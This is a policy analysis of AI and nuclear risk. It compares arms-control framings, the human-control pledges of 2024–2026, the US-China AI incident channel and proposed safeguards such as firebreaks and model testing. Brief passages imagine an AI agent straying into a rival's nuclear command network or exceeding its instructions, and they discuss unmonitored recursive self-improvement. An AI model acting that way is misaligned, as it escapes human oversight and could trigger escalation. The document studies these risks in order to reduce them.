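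Rand preferred separate talks among AI specialists, strategists and officials, on subjects narrow enough to define. They could begin with AI analysis of satellite images for treaty verification and postpone AI in nuclear command, which is a vaguer and more contentious subject. The main nuclear forums could take up the results later. She modeled these talks on the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, although she acknowledged that this group had not even agreed on definitions.

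Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, an American advocacy group, takes the opposite view in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026). He argues that governments can no longer deal with AI and nuclear war separately. He urged Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to open talks on both nuclear risk and AI in nuclear weapons systems at their September 2026 summit.

A hypothetical example shows where the two views differ. Suppose an AI accord negotiated alone has a 60% chance of success, and a limit on missiles has a 20% chance. If negotiators combine them in a package that must be accepted or rejected as a whole, and the two outcomes are independent, the package has only a 12% chance. If the two agreements are equally valuable, the package is better than separate negotiations only if its chance of success is above 40%. If the missile limit is worth three times as much as the AI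 accord, the threshold is 30%. In either case, including AI would have to make the missile limit far easier to agree on for the package to be the better choice.

Supporters of AI talks do not have to want a package deal. They can argue that success on AI might build trust and make a later missile limit more likely. If they are right, nuclear talks should become easier after an AI agreement. If Rand's first worry is right, AI talks should advance while taking time and attention away from nuclear talks.

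### Promises of human control

The AI-risk framing had its first success at the highest level in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that the decision to use nuclear weapons must stay in human hands. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report, treats this agreement as the precedent for the promises of 2026. The agreement came quickly by the standards of arms control, three years after Pentagon officials had found Chris McGuire's proposal for such a rule weird.

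One reason for the speed is that the promise required so little change. American policy had required a human in the loop since 2022, so Biden gave up nothing, and there is no public evidence that China had planned to let a machine decide. The statement still has some value, because a later president would find it more awkward to abandon a promise made to a rival than a domestic policy. But it is a political promise with no means of verification. Even if an inspector confirmed today that a launch needed a person's approval, the next software update could change that. The statement also covers only the final decision, not the warnings and advice that shape it.

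The United Nations General Assembly passed its first resolution on military AI in December 2024, after smaller groups of states had discussed the subject elsewhere, according to *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). On 1 December 2025 it adopted resolution 80/23, on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations summary. The resolution demands that "human control and oversight" continue until states have eliminated their nuclear weapons.

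Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. The other three did not support it either, according to *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies. Yet most of the nine accept the principle of human control. India, for example, told the Assembly in October 2026 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

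The resolution's wording may explain part of this. The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) goes beyond the decision to launch, and its opening calls the total elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use. This is a form of the linkage Rand feared, though here the link ran from AI to disarmament. A nuclear-armed state could not support the text on AI without also endorsing a view of its arsenal that it may reject.

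In November 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on the nuclear text and on a broader resolution about military AI. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* gives the results as 115 to 8 with 44 abstentions for the nuclear text, and 166 to 5 with five abstentions for the broader one. The difference gives a rough idea of how much support the nuclear subject lost. The United States and Russia opposed both, so a text without the disarmament language would probably not have won them over.

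General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations, and this one has no system of inspection. RSIS argues that it still provides a platform for further talks about human control. ORF's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3*, a commentary from an Indian think tank, also describes it as a cautious step towards lower risk, but one limited by rivalry and by the divide between nuclear-armed and non-nuclear states. The platform cannot change how nuclear-armed states run their forces if those states do not want to use it.

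Governments that promise human control may mean different things by it. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement that people should keep control, but no shared definition and no agreed list of the actions it covers. One government may mean that a person must approve each step, and another that a person supervises and can intervene. Definitions of NC3 also differ, so two governments could ban "AI in NC3" and understand the ban differently. In China the term refers mainly to the software and applications of technical command systems, whereas the American definition covers everything from situational awareness to force management.

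### The end of nuclear limits

Meanwhile New START, the main achievement of the nuclear-risk framing, expired in February 2026. The treaty legally bound the United States and Russia to cap their deployed strategic weapons, exchange declarations and allow inspections, though inspections had stopped years before it expired. The two governments have no successor to it. Trump wants "a new, improved and modernised" agreement that includes China, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). China has little reason to accept the same limits as the United States and Russia, because its arsenal is much smaller than theirs.

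Nothing suggests that talk of AI caused this. The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) that Trump has sought a three-way treaty since his first term and China has consistently refused. That term ended in January 2021, before AI was a regular subject of nuclear diplomacy. Russia's refusals were over Ukraine, not AI. After New START expired, the Trump administration promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control, but in September 2026 Kimball saw no constructive engagement with China or Russia.

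The NPT review conference ended in May 2026 without consensus, according to the Jiji Press report *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. The enthusiasm for AI at the Geneva meeting had not led to agreement, but it probably did not cause the failure, since the previous two review conferences, in 2015 and 2022, had also failed.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states are also reportedly holding closed consultations on strategic stability and AI within the NPT process, according to Pravda.Ru, a Russian outlet and a weak source, which cites the Arms Control Association. If so, the talks have not gone far. Kimball, who heads that association, wrote that nuclear-weapon states had failed to hold sustained discussions on how to put human control into practice. Closed talks might allow more candour than public conferences, but states without nuclear weapons have no say in them,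 and outsiders cannot judge whether they change anything.

Broad resolutions on nuclear danger have no better record than the resolution on AI. India has promoted a resolution against keeping weapons on hair-trigger alert every year since 1998, according to News India Times. Russia and the United States still keep many of their warheads on high alert. Japan's resolution on abolishing nuclear weapons passed the disarmament committee for the 33rd year running in October 2026, with 150 votes. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) lists China, Russia and North Korea among the seven opponents, and the United States and France among those that abstained.

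### A channel for AI incidents

The United States and China, by contrast, made AI a regular subject of their summits in 2026. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced a planned protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors, as CFR's *Trump Wraps China Visit* reports. The meeting achieved less on nuclear issues. Both governments spoke of "strategic stability", which American arms controllers use for a balance in which nobody gains by striking first. But CFR's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* says that China also meant respect for its "core interests" and limits on competition in general.

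The two presidents signed no formal agreement on AI when they met again in Washington in September, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). But they announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for the two governments to report AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The texts agree on the substance, although the American one uses Trump's preferred term "super intelligence" (SI) where the Chinese one uses "AI".

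Bessent later said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted to prevent misunderstandings between them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The exchange of testing methods resembles the narrow technical work Rand recommended, and it is taking place outside the nuclear forums. But the full agenda is much broader than she had in mind, and cabinet members rather than technical specialists have represented it publicly.

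Neither government's text mentions nuclear weapons, but the channel could still matter in a nuclear crisis. If an American AI agent strayed into a Chinese military network, Washington could use the channel to explain the intrusion before Beijing mistook it for preparation for an attack. Beijing might not believe the explanation, since a government preparing a real attack would have good reason to say the same thing. Shared technical evidence and a record of honest alerts in calmer times would make the explanation more convincing.

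The message would also have to reach the right people. In 1995, Norway notified Russia about its research rocket, but the notice did not reach the radar operators who needed it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements had not specified who would staff the new channel or what would happen after an alert. Neither government can easily tell whether the other has withheld news of an incident, though each can see whether the other attends meetings.

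### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November, their third meeting that year. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said that people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

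The Chinese account is more cautious. Global Times (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for better communication to guard against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's recommendation rather than an agreement between the two leaders, and it does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding Bessent described. He may have described it accurately, but China has not publicly committed to his version.

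As worded, that version is much broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 statement because it extends to conventional war, but it is less clear about which decisions it covers. Such a rule could reduce the danger of inadvertent escalation if it made an officer check whether a target might house nuclear weapons before an AI-directed strike. But a single approval of a whole campaign would satisfy the words "a human being involved", even if software then chose every target. Centrum.cz asks whether one approval is enough or whether a commander must confirm each attack. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

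The understanding did nothing to slow the race for advanced AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump rejected global regulation of the technology on the day of the meeting. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent stressed that the understanding would not affect competition. Rand had expected governments to lose interest in AI talks that seemed to restrict innovation, so the two leaders may have been able to agree because the understanding left competition alone. For the same reason, it does nothing to reduce the danger of a war over AI.

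Later the same day Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin for about 70 minutes, in the first summit of the three largest nuclear powers. The declaration they issued (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026) has four points, on UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials and nuclear war. In the fourth, the leaders reaffirm that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promise a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation. The declaration does not mention AI. Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, compared the three governments' published versions and found that they differed mainly in the order of the names.

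Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the promise of dialogue has no date, format or commitment to a treaty. Putin told reporters afterwards that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismisses its famous sentence as a vow that Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had made 41 years earlier. A slightly kinder reading is possible, because two years after that vow Washington and Moscow signed a treaty abolishing a whole class of missiles. But the five recognised nuclear-weapon states repeated the sentence in January 2022, and Russia invaded Ukraine the following month. Since the sentence has been followed by both arms control and war, the declaration should be judged by whether talks follow.

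Pravda.Ru also cites a South China Morning Post report that, around the time of the summit, the three countries were discussing a joint commitment to keep nuclear use under human control. If that is correct, they did not get it into the declaration, and the three governments found it easier to sign an old sentence about nuclear war than a new one about AI.

### Did AI help nuclear diplomacy or displace it?

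| Step | What it binds states to | Can others check? | Effect of AI talk on nuclear limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | A political promise that people decide on nuclear use | No | None visible |
| Resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nothing, as it is a recommendation | No | None visible |
| End of New START, February 2026 | No limits since then | Only through each side's own intelligence | No sign that AI contributed |
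| NPT review conference, May 2026 | No agreed document | Nothing to check | AI did not rescue the talks |
| US–China AI dialogue and channel, September 2026 | Meetings and alerts about incidents | Meetings yes, withheld alerts no | AI advanced while nuclear talks did not |
| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Unwritten, and known only from the American side | No | None visible |
| US–Russia–China declaration, November 2026 | Nuclear talks without a date | Only whether talks take place | AI is absent from the text |

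So far, little evidence supports the hope that AI would revive nuclear diplomacy. New START expired fifteen months after Biden and Xi agreed on human control, and the review conference failed three months later. The Shenzhen declaration may be a late benefit of the AI contacts. On the same trip, Bessent reported a "very robust discussion" about containing the growth of nuclear weapons, according to Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026). But Trump had wanted nuclear talks for years, and nobody has shown that the AI dialogue persuaded China to join them.

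Rand's fear of diverted attention has only slightly more support. The September summit comes closest to an example, because Kimball had called for talks on both nuclear risk and AI, and the two presidents set up a dialogue only on AI. But AI could have displaced nuclear talks only if China had been willing to hold them, which is doubtful given its long record of refusal.

Her case for keeping the subjects apart has better support. The bilateral AI dialogue went ahead while arms control made no progress, and the UN resolution that joined AI to disarmament won no support from the states it concerned. Both outcomes fit her prediction about linkage, but these are only two cases, and the Trump administration had its own reasons for wanting the dialogue.

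The talks Rand took as her model have since shown that a separate forum does not guarantee results. In November 2026, after years of work on autonomous weapons, states agreed to keep discussing possible rules for another two years. About 100 countries wanted regulation, but Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed it. Russian resistance further weakened the text, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Rand wanted technical understanding more than binding rules, so this is not a complete failure by her standard. But the obstacle in these talks was that governments with useful weapons did not want limits on them, rather than any nuclear dispute.

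The same reluctance explains most of the record under both framings. Leaders have agreed never to fight a nuclear war and never to let a machine start one, but neither promise required them to change a weapon, a procedure or a budget. The AI-risk framing has lately produced more agreements of this kind and has opened a new channel between Washington and Beijing. Only the nuclear-risk framing has produced binding limits that the other side could check, and the last of those between the United States and Russia has ended.

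In 2024, Williams and colleagues asked specialists about an AI policy consisting of a joint risk assessment followed by a moratorium on high-risk uses. Nothing agreed by late November 2026 comes close to that. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could name the offices that will run the incident channel or set a date for the nuclear talks they promised in Shenzhen.

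## What policymakers should put first

Governments can take most of the measures that could reduce AI-related nuclear danger without a rival's consent. A defence ministry can, for example, test a model, rewrite a launch plan or restrict its own cyber agents. Other measures, such as a limit on missiles, achieve little unless the rival also adopts them. Policymakers setting priorities therefore have to weigh how much a measure would achieve against how soon governments are likely to adopt it.

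The broadest recent list of proposals comes from a July 2026 meeting at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate near Rome. More than 200 people attended, including Nobel laureates, nuclear specialists and AI experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Clarke, *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, 2026). Their appeal, the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026), calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, lower alert levels, a halt to the growth of arsenals and a coordinated slowdown of the most advanced AI. It draws on both framings but does not rank its requests, and the word "reckless" leaves open what the treaty would forbid. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, called the appeal a useful starting point whose value depends on governments turning it into rules.

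### General nuclear measures

Moving away from prompt launch and lowering alert levels both make any false alarm less dangerous. Moving away from prompt launch means preparing to decide how to respond after an attack has landed rather than in the minutes before. A president could order this alone. Planners would stop treating launch under attack as an expected response, exercises would rehearse the hours after a strike, and money would go to command posts and radio links that could survive one. Lowering alert levels goes further, because crews would need hours or days to ready the weapons.

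The main drawback is that outsiders cannot see a launch plan. A state that changes its plan reduces the danger from its own false alarms, but its rival may not believe the change and may keep procedures for a fast launch. Lower alert levels are easier to observe, but a state that raised them again in a crisis might seem to be preparing an attack. Delay could also make the change harder. Su and colleagues warn that a state worried about AI's effect on its retaliatory forces may adopt launch on warning to preserve deterrence. The four false alarms between 1979 and 1995 give this measure stronger evidence than most other proposals have, though nobody has a good estimate of how much it would cut the total risk.

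Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, recommends judging the risks of AI within a country's broader nuclear posture. For example, the same false report of an attack from an AI warning model could start a war if the country plans to launch before incoming missiles land, but might cause no more than half an hour of terror if it plans to wait.

The Rome appeal calls for fail-safe reviews, in which governments search their own systems for dangerous faults, to cover manipulation by AI. Such reviews suit faults like the misplaced test data of 1979 and the bad chip of 1980, which were cheap to fix once people knew about them. They are less useful against faults that no reviewer imagines. Because the results are usually secret, a ministry can also carry out a poor review without anyone outside noticing.

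Crisis hotlines help with escalation as well as false alarms. Two governments can set one up on their own, although the specialists surveyed in 2024 gave their highest rating to a secure network for the leaders of all nuclear states. A hotline is cheap and needs no agreement about weapons, but it only helps if the other side answers.

In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*, Kimball (2026) proposes a freeze on strategic launchers by the five nuclear-weapon states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Russia and the United States each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, including silos that are still empty, and Britain and France together have about 96. Kimball thinks each side could verify the freeze remotely with its own satellites and other intelligence.

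A freeze of this kind counts launchers rather than warheads. China could still fill its silos, and the United States and Russia could put more warheads on existing missiles. The freeze would slow an arms race but do nothing about a false alarm. It would also prevent states from building more launchers in response to better detection. States worried about AI might therefore accept a freeze more readily if it let them replace silos with submarines or mobile launchers, even though those are harder to count.

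The Nobel Laureate Assembly's *Primer on Nuclear Declaration* points out that New START left out battlefield weapons and missile defence, and calls for a successor that covers the full American and Russian arsenals. Each addition to the treaty would close a gap, but would also give negotiators another issue to resolve.

Each state can make its nuclear forces more survivable without a treaty by buying submarines, decoys and backup communications. These are expensive and slow to build, and a rival may see the purchases as part of an arms race. Limits on hypersonic gliders would be cheaper, but the United States, Russia and China would all have to accept them, and submarine-launched missiles could still arrive just as quickly.

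### AI rules inside nuclear systems

Most nuclear-armed states already accept human control in principle, so the remaining work is to define it. At the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for informing and executing a president's decisions to begin or end nuclear use. Russia promised that human judgment plays a "decisive role". Neither promise lists the steps that a person must perform. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* also records Russia's objection to terms like "explainability" in international agreements, on the grounds that international law does not define them. The objection may be an excuse, but a list of steps would answer it better than another abstract term would.

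Pugwash, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons, offers a more practical definition in *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2026). Twenty specialists took part in the workshop. Under this definition, decision-makers must understand the systems they use, be able to challenge the output, and have independent assessments and enough authority and time to reject the AI's recommendations.

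Officials could check most of the conditions in the Pugwash definition, for example by counting how many of the assessments that reach a president have not passed through the same model. Enough time is the hardest condition to meet, because a president with seven minutes to deliberate can hardly question a model's output and wait for a second opinion. A government that wanted to meet the definition would therefore have to change its launch plans as well as its software.

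Kimball also proposes a more mechanical safeguard, which he calls firebreaks: automatic blocks in command systems that stop any step towards nuclear use or escalation without human approval. In his first example, AI that helps with early warning would have no physical connection to launch authority, so a model could put a result on an officer's screen but could not send anything to the missiles. In his second, AI would have no part in choosing targets for nuclear war plans or in "adaptive targeting", the selection of new targets once a nuclear war has begun.

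The Pugwash participants also propose stronger authentication of orders and restrictions on silent software updates. The restrictions matter because a system that passed every test may behave differently after an update.

A firebreak works best against unauthorized launch, the route that existing safeguards already cover best. It does much less about false information, because an officer who believes a model's report will pass it on despite the firebreak. Engineers also have to ensure that the firebreak cannot stop a valid order and that an enemy cannot trigger it. Nobody has published tests of such a system. Detailed options may come from a project that the European Leadership Network runs with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab and describes in *Firebreaks*.

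Any firebreak would have to accommodate software already in use. Kimball quotes Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, who told Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission because they help it analyse large streams of data. A ban on AI in target selection would have to define where sorting ends and selection begins, which is hard when AI already sorts many of the satellite images that planners use.

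The Federation of American Scientists uses "firebreak" to mean an administrative barrier against function creep. For example, before a maintenance program could help to assess an attack, it would need a new review, new tests and new approval. This is probably more useful than an automatic block, though less dramatic, because it affects the information that reaches leaders and a ministry can impose it by memo.

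Both kinds of firebreak depend on knowing what the software does. The Federation of American Scientists' memo on risk assessment proposes that five American defence and nuclear bodies write common guidance. Evaluators would measure how often a model confidently presents false content, using data similar to what it would encounter in use, and check whether operators defer to it too much. They would also attack the model and its operators together to see how both behave.

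The memo would put Strategic Command and the Pentagon's chief AI office in charge of running the tests. It would also give that office and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, a place on the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the defence and energy departments make decisions about the arsenal. The AI office and DARPA could join a subcommittee without a change in the law.

The United States could do all this alone. The danger is that commanders will use a model more freely because it has been certified. Participants in the Federation's roundtable described current models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so a good result on one task is little guide to how a model will do on another. They wanted separate tests for each use. The case for testing is fairly strong, because experiments have already shown models giving different answers to the same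 crisis, but nobody has shown how much safer the tests would make nuclear command.

Tests run by the agency that wants the software also need an outside check. Kimball wants independent audits and regular reports by military officials on which AI tools they use in nuclear operations. The reports would go to a standing group of government experts from many countries. Nuclear-armed states will resist telling foreigners about weaknesses in their command systems, so the first reports would probably lack detail. A legislature could get more detail in closed session and could start sooner.

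### AI rules outside nuclear systems

Melanie Sisson, an American specialist at the Brookings Institution think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang, a Chinese specialist at Fudan University, made the most specific proposals on cyberattacks in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, shortly before the September 2026 summit. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has publicly endorsed the proposals, according to the Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

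Sisson argues that only a person should be able to initiate an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously or to decide on nuclear use, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Jiang also wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term for different degrees of autonomy.

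These rules would still permit an attack that a person had approved. The Rome appeal goes further and calls on states to prevent all cyber operations against NC3. The broader rule makes more sense for the victim, because a government that finds hostile code in its warning network is in danger regardless of who sent it. But militaries want to keep the option of attacking these systems, and intelligence agencies want to keep spying on them, so the narrow rule is easier for states to accept. It also covers the new case of an AI agent that malfunctions or exceeds its instructions.

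A government can impose the narrow rule on its own agents immediately by limiting which networks they may enter and requiring approval to enter any others. It might not know which foreign networks carry nuclear orders, especially where one satellite or cable serves both nuclear and conventional forces, and a rival could not verify the limit. The government still gains by keeping the limit, since an unplanned intrusion into a rival's nuclear command could be disastrous for both countries.

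Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive AI might react automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake this for an attack. The first country could then call to explain that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The civilian incident channel that Washington and Beijing announced in September partly overlaps with this proposal, but it is unclear whether messages sent through it would reach a military command in time.

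The existing US-China military hotline has a discouraging record. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University notes that Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon in February 2023. She attributes such silences to a hierarchy in which nobody wants to speak before the top leaders have decided on a response, which may take days. A hotline this slow cannot help when a missile is half an hour away, but it could help after an intrusion that takes investigators a week to trace. Officials could practise using it in the meantime.

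Conventional weapons need rules as well. The Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024) warned that none of the main AI initiatives dealt adequately with escalation caused by autonomous weapons or decision-support software. An army could require a person to check for nuclear forces near any target that AI suggests. This would be cheap and require no treaty, though it would slow strikes and depend on good intelligence about where the other side keeps its nuclear weapons.

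Limits on the AI race are the most ambitious proposal in this group. The Rome appeal calls on governments to forbid fully automated "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems without people, unless someone can monitor the process and halt it if necessary. It also calls on states and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible through shared evaluations and verification. A single government can require monitoring and a way to halt the process within its own borders, but a slowdown needs at least the United States and China, because each would fear that the other was using the pause to catch up.

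Checking an AI slowdown would be harder than checking a nuclear treaty. In an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable, Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment explains that inspectors know in advance roughly how much enriched uranium or plutonium matters. It is much less clear how much computing power makes an AI system dangerous, because the system's data, training methods and design also affect the danger. Private firms also make and own most of the chips, while the material in weapons programmes is a state monopoly.

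### Uses of AI that lower risk

AI can also help reduce nuclear risk. The Federation's roundtable suggested starting with maintenance, logistics, initial sorting of images, support for verification and searching for flaws in a country's own software. These uses leave time to find mistakes, and a government can begin without anyone else's agreement. Searching for flaws looks especially worthwhile because it would protect NC3 from human intruders as well as AI. But the same tool can find flaws in a rival's network, so it may worry the other side.

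Both the benefit and the risk of using AI are larger in early warning. The Pugwash participants note that checking AI's output may take up any time it saves. If software delivers an assessment three minutes sooner but officers need three minutes to decide whether to trust it, the president has no more time to decide than before.

The most contentious idea is to let AI help a president choose among strike options. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* defends this by comparing it with current practice, in which a president has a few minutes and a few prepared plans. A tool that estimated the military effect and civilian deaths of each option might allow a more careful choice. The criticism of current practice is fair, but the tool would be hard to test, and it would make it easier to act quickly when waiting might be wiser. A plan to wait would instead give the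 president hours to get human advice.

### The measures compared

The evidence ratings below are judgments about whether a measure would reduce the chance of nuclear war, not whether it is a good idea in general.

| Measure | Pathways it covers | Can one state act alone? | What could go wrong | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away from prompt launch | False alarms, hasty response to a real attack | Yes, for its own mistakes | A rival may see silos as easier targets | Fairly strong, from past false alarms |
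| Fail-safe reviews | False alarms, unauthorized launch | Yes | Secrecy can hide a poor review | Moderate, from past faults and expert forecasts |
| Crisis hotlines | Escalation, false alarms | No, at least two | Nobody answers | Moderate |
| Launcher freeze | Arms racing, deliberate attack | No, ideally five states | States add warheads instead | Weak for AI-related risk |
| Limits on gliders | False alarms, surprise attack | No, all the main owners | Other missiles still leave little time | Weak to moderate |
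| Survivable forces | Deliberate attack, hasty launch | Yes | Too slow for a detection breakthrough | Fairly strong for current technology |
| Working definition of human control | False alarms, bad advice | Yes, but a shared one needs rivals | Vague terms hide real differences | Weak, as nobody has tested one |
| Firebreaks | Unauthorized launch, some escalation | Yes | False information still gets through | Sound in principle, no public tests |
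| Testing and risk assessment | False alarms, bad advice | Yes | A pass encourages overuse | Moderate |
| Reports and audits | False alarms, bad advice | At home, yes | Officials disclose too little | Weak |
| No autonomous attacks on NC3 | Escalation, false alarms | For its own agents, yes | Nobody can verify it | Weak, mostly expert judgment |
| AI-incident hotline | Escalation after an intrusion | No, at least two | The explanation comes late or sounds false | Weak |
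| Limits on the AI race | Preventive war, misaligned AI | Partly, at home | Secret projects, a rival pulling ahead | Weak, and dependent on future AI |
| Low-risk uses of AI | Cyber intrusion, cheating on treaties | Yes | Function creep | Moderate for searching records, weak elsewhere |

The measures that one state can adopt alone also generally have better evidence behind them. This is partly luck and partly because engineers and historians can study a faulty warning system, while predicting the effects of a future race or a new treaty involves much more guesswork.

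### Four rival rankings

In an AI Frontiers article on AI and nuclear war, the strategist P. W. Singer sharply criticises current priorities. He ranks bans on AI launch decisions near the bottom because he thinks leaders would never hand over the most important decision of their lives. He would first reduce the incentives for arms races, partly by improving defences, and teach political and military leaders what AI can do. In arms control, he would start with hypersonic weapons.

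Singer's case for education draws on the 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in bombers and then in missiles. He thinks both myths contributed to the Cuban missile crisis. Exaggerated claims about a rival's AI could do similar harm and would be harder to correct.

Singer is persuasive about launch bans, at least for governments whose leaders feel secure. His argument does not apply to other rules inside nuclear systems, such as tests and independent assessments, which concern what leaders believe rather than who decides. His argument about gliders is weaker than it looks because they reduce warning less than he suggests. "Improving defences" needs care because, although better cyber defence makes a state's ability to retaliate more secure, better missile defence may make its rival fear for its own ability to retaliate.

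Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient. He also wants nuclear-armed states to give up prompt retaliation and declare that their weapons exist only to deter nuclear attack. Combining human control with these changes is the main strength of his ranking, because giving up prompt retaliation would give people time to exercise that control. The Rome appeal has much the same content, but it isn't independent support because Kimball spoke at the assembly.

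Kimball's programme is difficult to carry out because it needs many governments to cooperate. In May 2026, by his own account, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states removed every passage of the review conference's draft that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations. The parts of his programme are therefore unlikely to be adopted at the same time. They don't have to be, because one state can change its posture and build firebreaks while the others refuse to talk.

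Sisson and Jiang begin with red lines and incident channels because an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Their agenda is narrow and has American and Chinese authors, which may help it win support in both capitals. It would do little about an ordinary false alarm, and a deal between the two countries would leave out Russia, India and Pakistan. The agenda is well suited to a summit but too limited for a defence ministry's programme.

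Others put control of the AI race first. Clarke reports that on 29 July 2026, more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders warned in "Pacing the Frontier" that they could be close to automating AI research. AI might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to set the pace of AI development deliberately, a request Clarke calls vague. If they are right, rules written for today's models could soon be out of date.

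Their warning concerns AI in general, so it does not show that slowing AI is the best way to prevent nuclear war. The Pugwash participants preferred rules on military uses of AI to trying to regulate all AI development. That is the better starting point for nuclear risk, since a rule on warning software can work whether or not the AI race slows. But a verified slowdown would require verification methods that may take years to develop. Governments should fund that research now, even if they doubt they will need it.

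The four rankings overlap more than their emphasis suggests. Singer and Kimball both want leaders to have more time, and Kimball, Sisson and Jiang all want human control to be clearly defined. None of them relies on a launch ban alone. They disagree mainly about whether to focus scarce diplomatic effort on missiles, AI incidents or AI development.

### What governments can do by 2030

The first tasks are those each nuclear-armed state can carry out alone. It can rewrite its plans so that leaders may wait out a reported attack, and hold a fail-safe review that lists every AI tool whose output can reach those leaders. It can keep launch equipment physically separate from AI, and keep at least one warning source free of shared models. It can test each remaining tool with the people who use it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation thinks the United States can do much on its own to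 reduce the risks of AI in early warning.

Moving away from prompt launch deserves the most political effort because it protects against false alarms from the most causes, but it is also the measure on this list that a president is most likely to refuse. Suppose, with made-up figures, that it would cut nuclear risk by 15% but has a 10% chance of adoption, while AI safeguards would cut the risk by 3% and have a 70% chance. The expected cuts are 1.5% and 2.1%. Different people would do the work, so a government can pursue both, and engineers should start on the safeguards without waiting for the president to decide. The expected cut from pursuing both is about 3.6%, or a little less if they overlap.

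People who understand both AI and nuclear operations are likely to be harder to find than money, so training them should start early. The Federation of American Scientists' memo cites an estimate of at least $1.7 trillion over 30 years for modernising American nuclear forces, or about $57 billion a year. One-thousandth of that annual sum would provide $57 million a year for testing AI.

Diplomacy should begin with the United States and China, because they already have a channel to build on. They could name the office responsible for each end of it, rehearse an incident and exchange promises about AI agents in nuclear networks. The Straits Times notes that AI has a formal place in the arms control department of China's foreign ministry, while in Washington several agencies share responsibility for it. Choosing one office to lead would require very little of the United States. A freeze on launchers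 and limits on gliders should follow, though agreement by 2030 seems unlikely.

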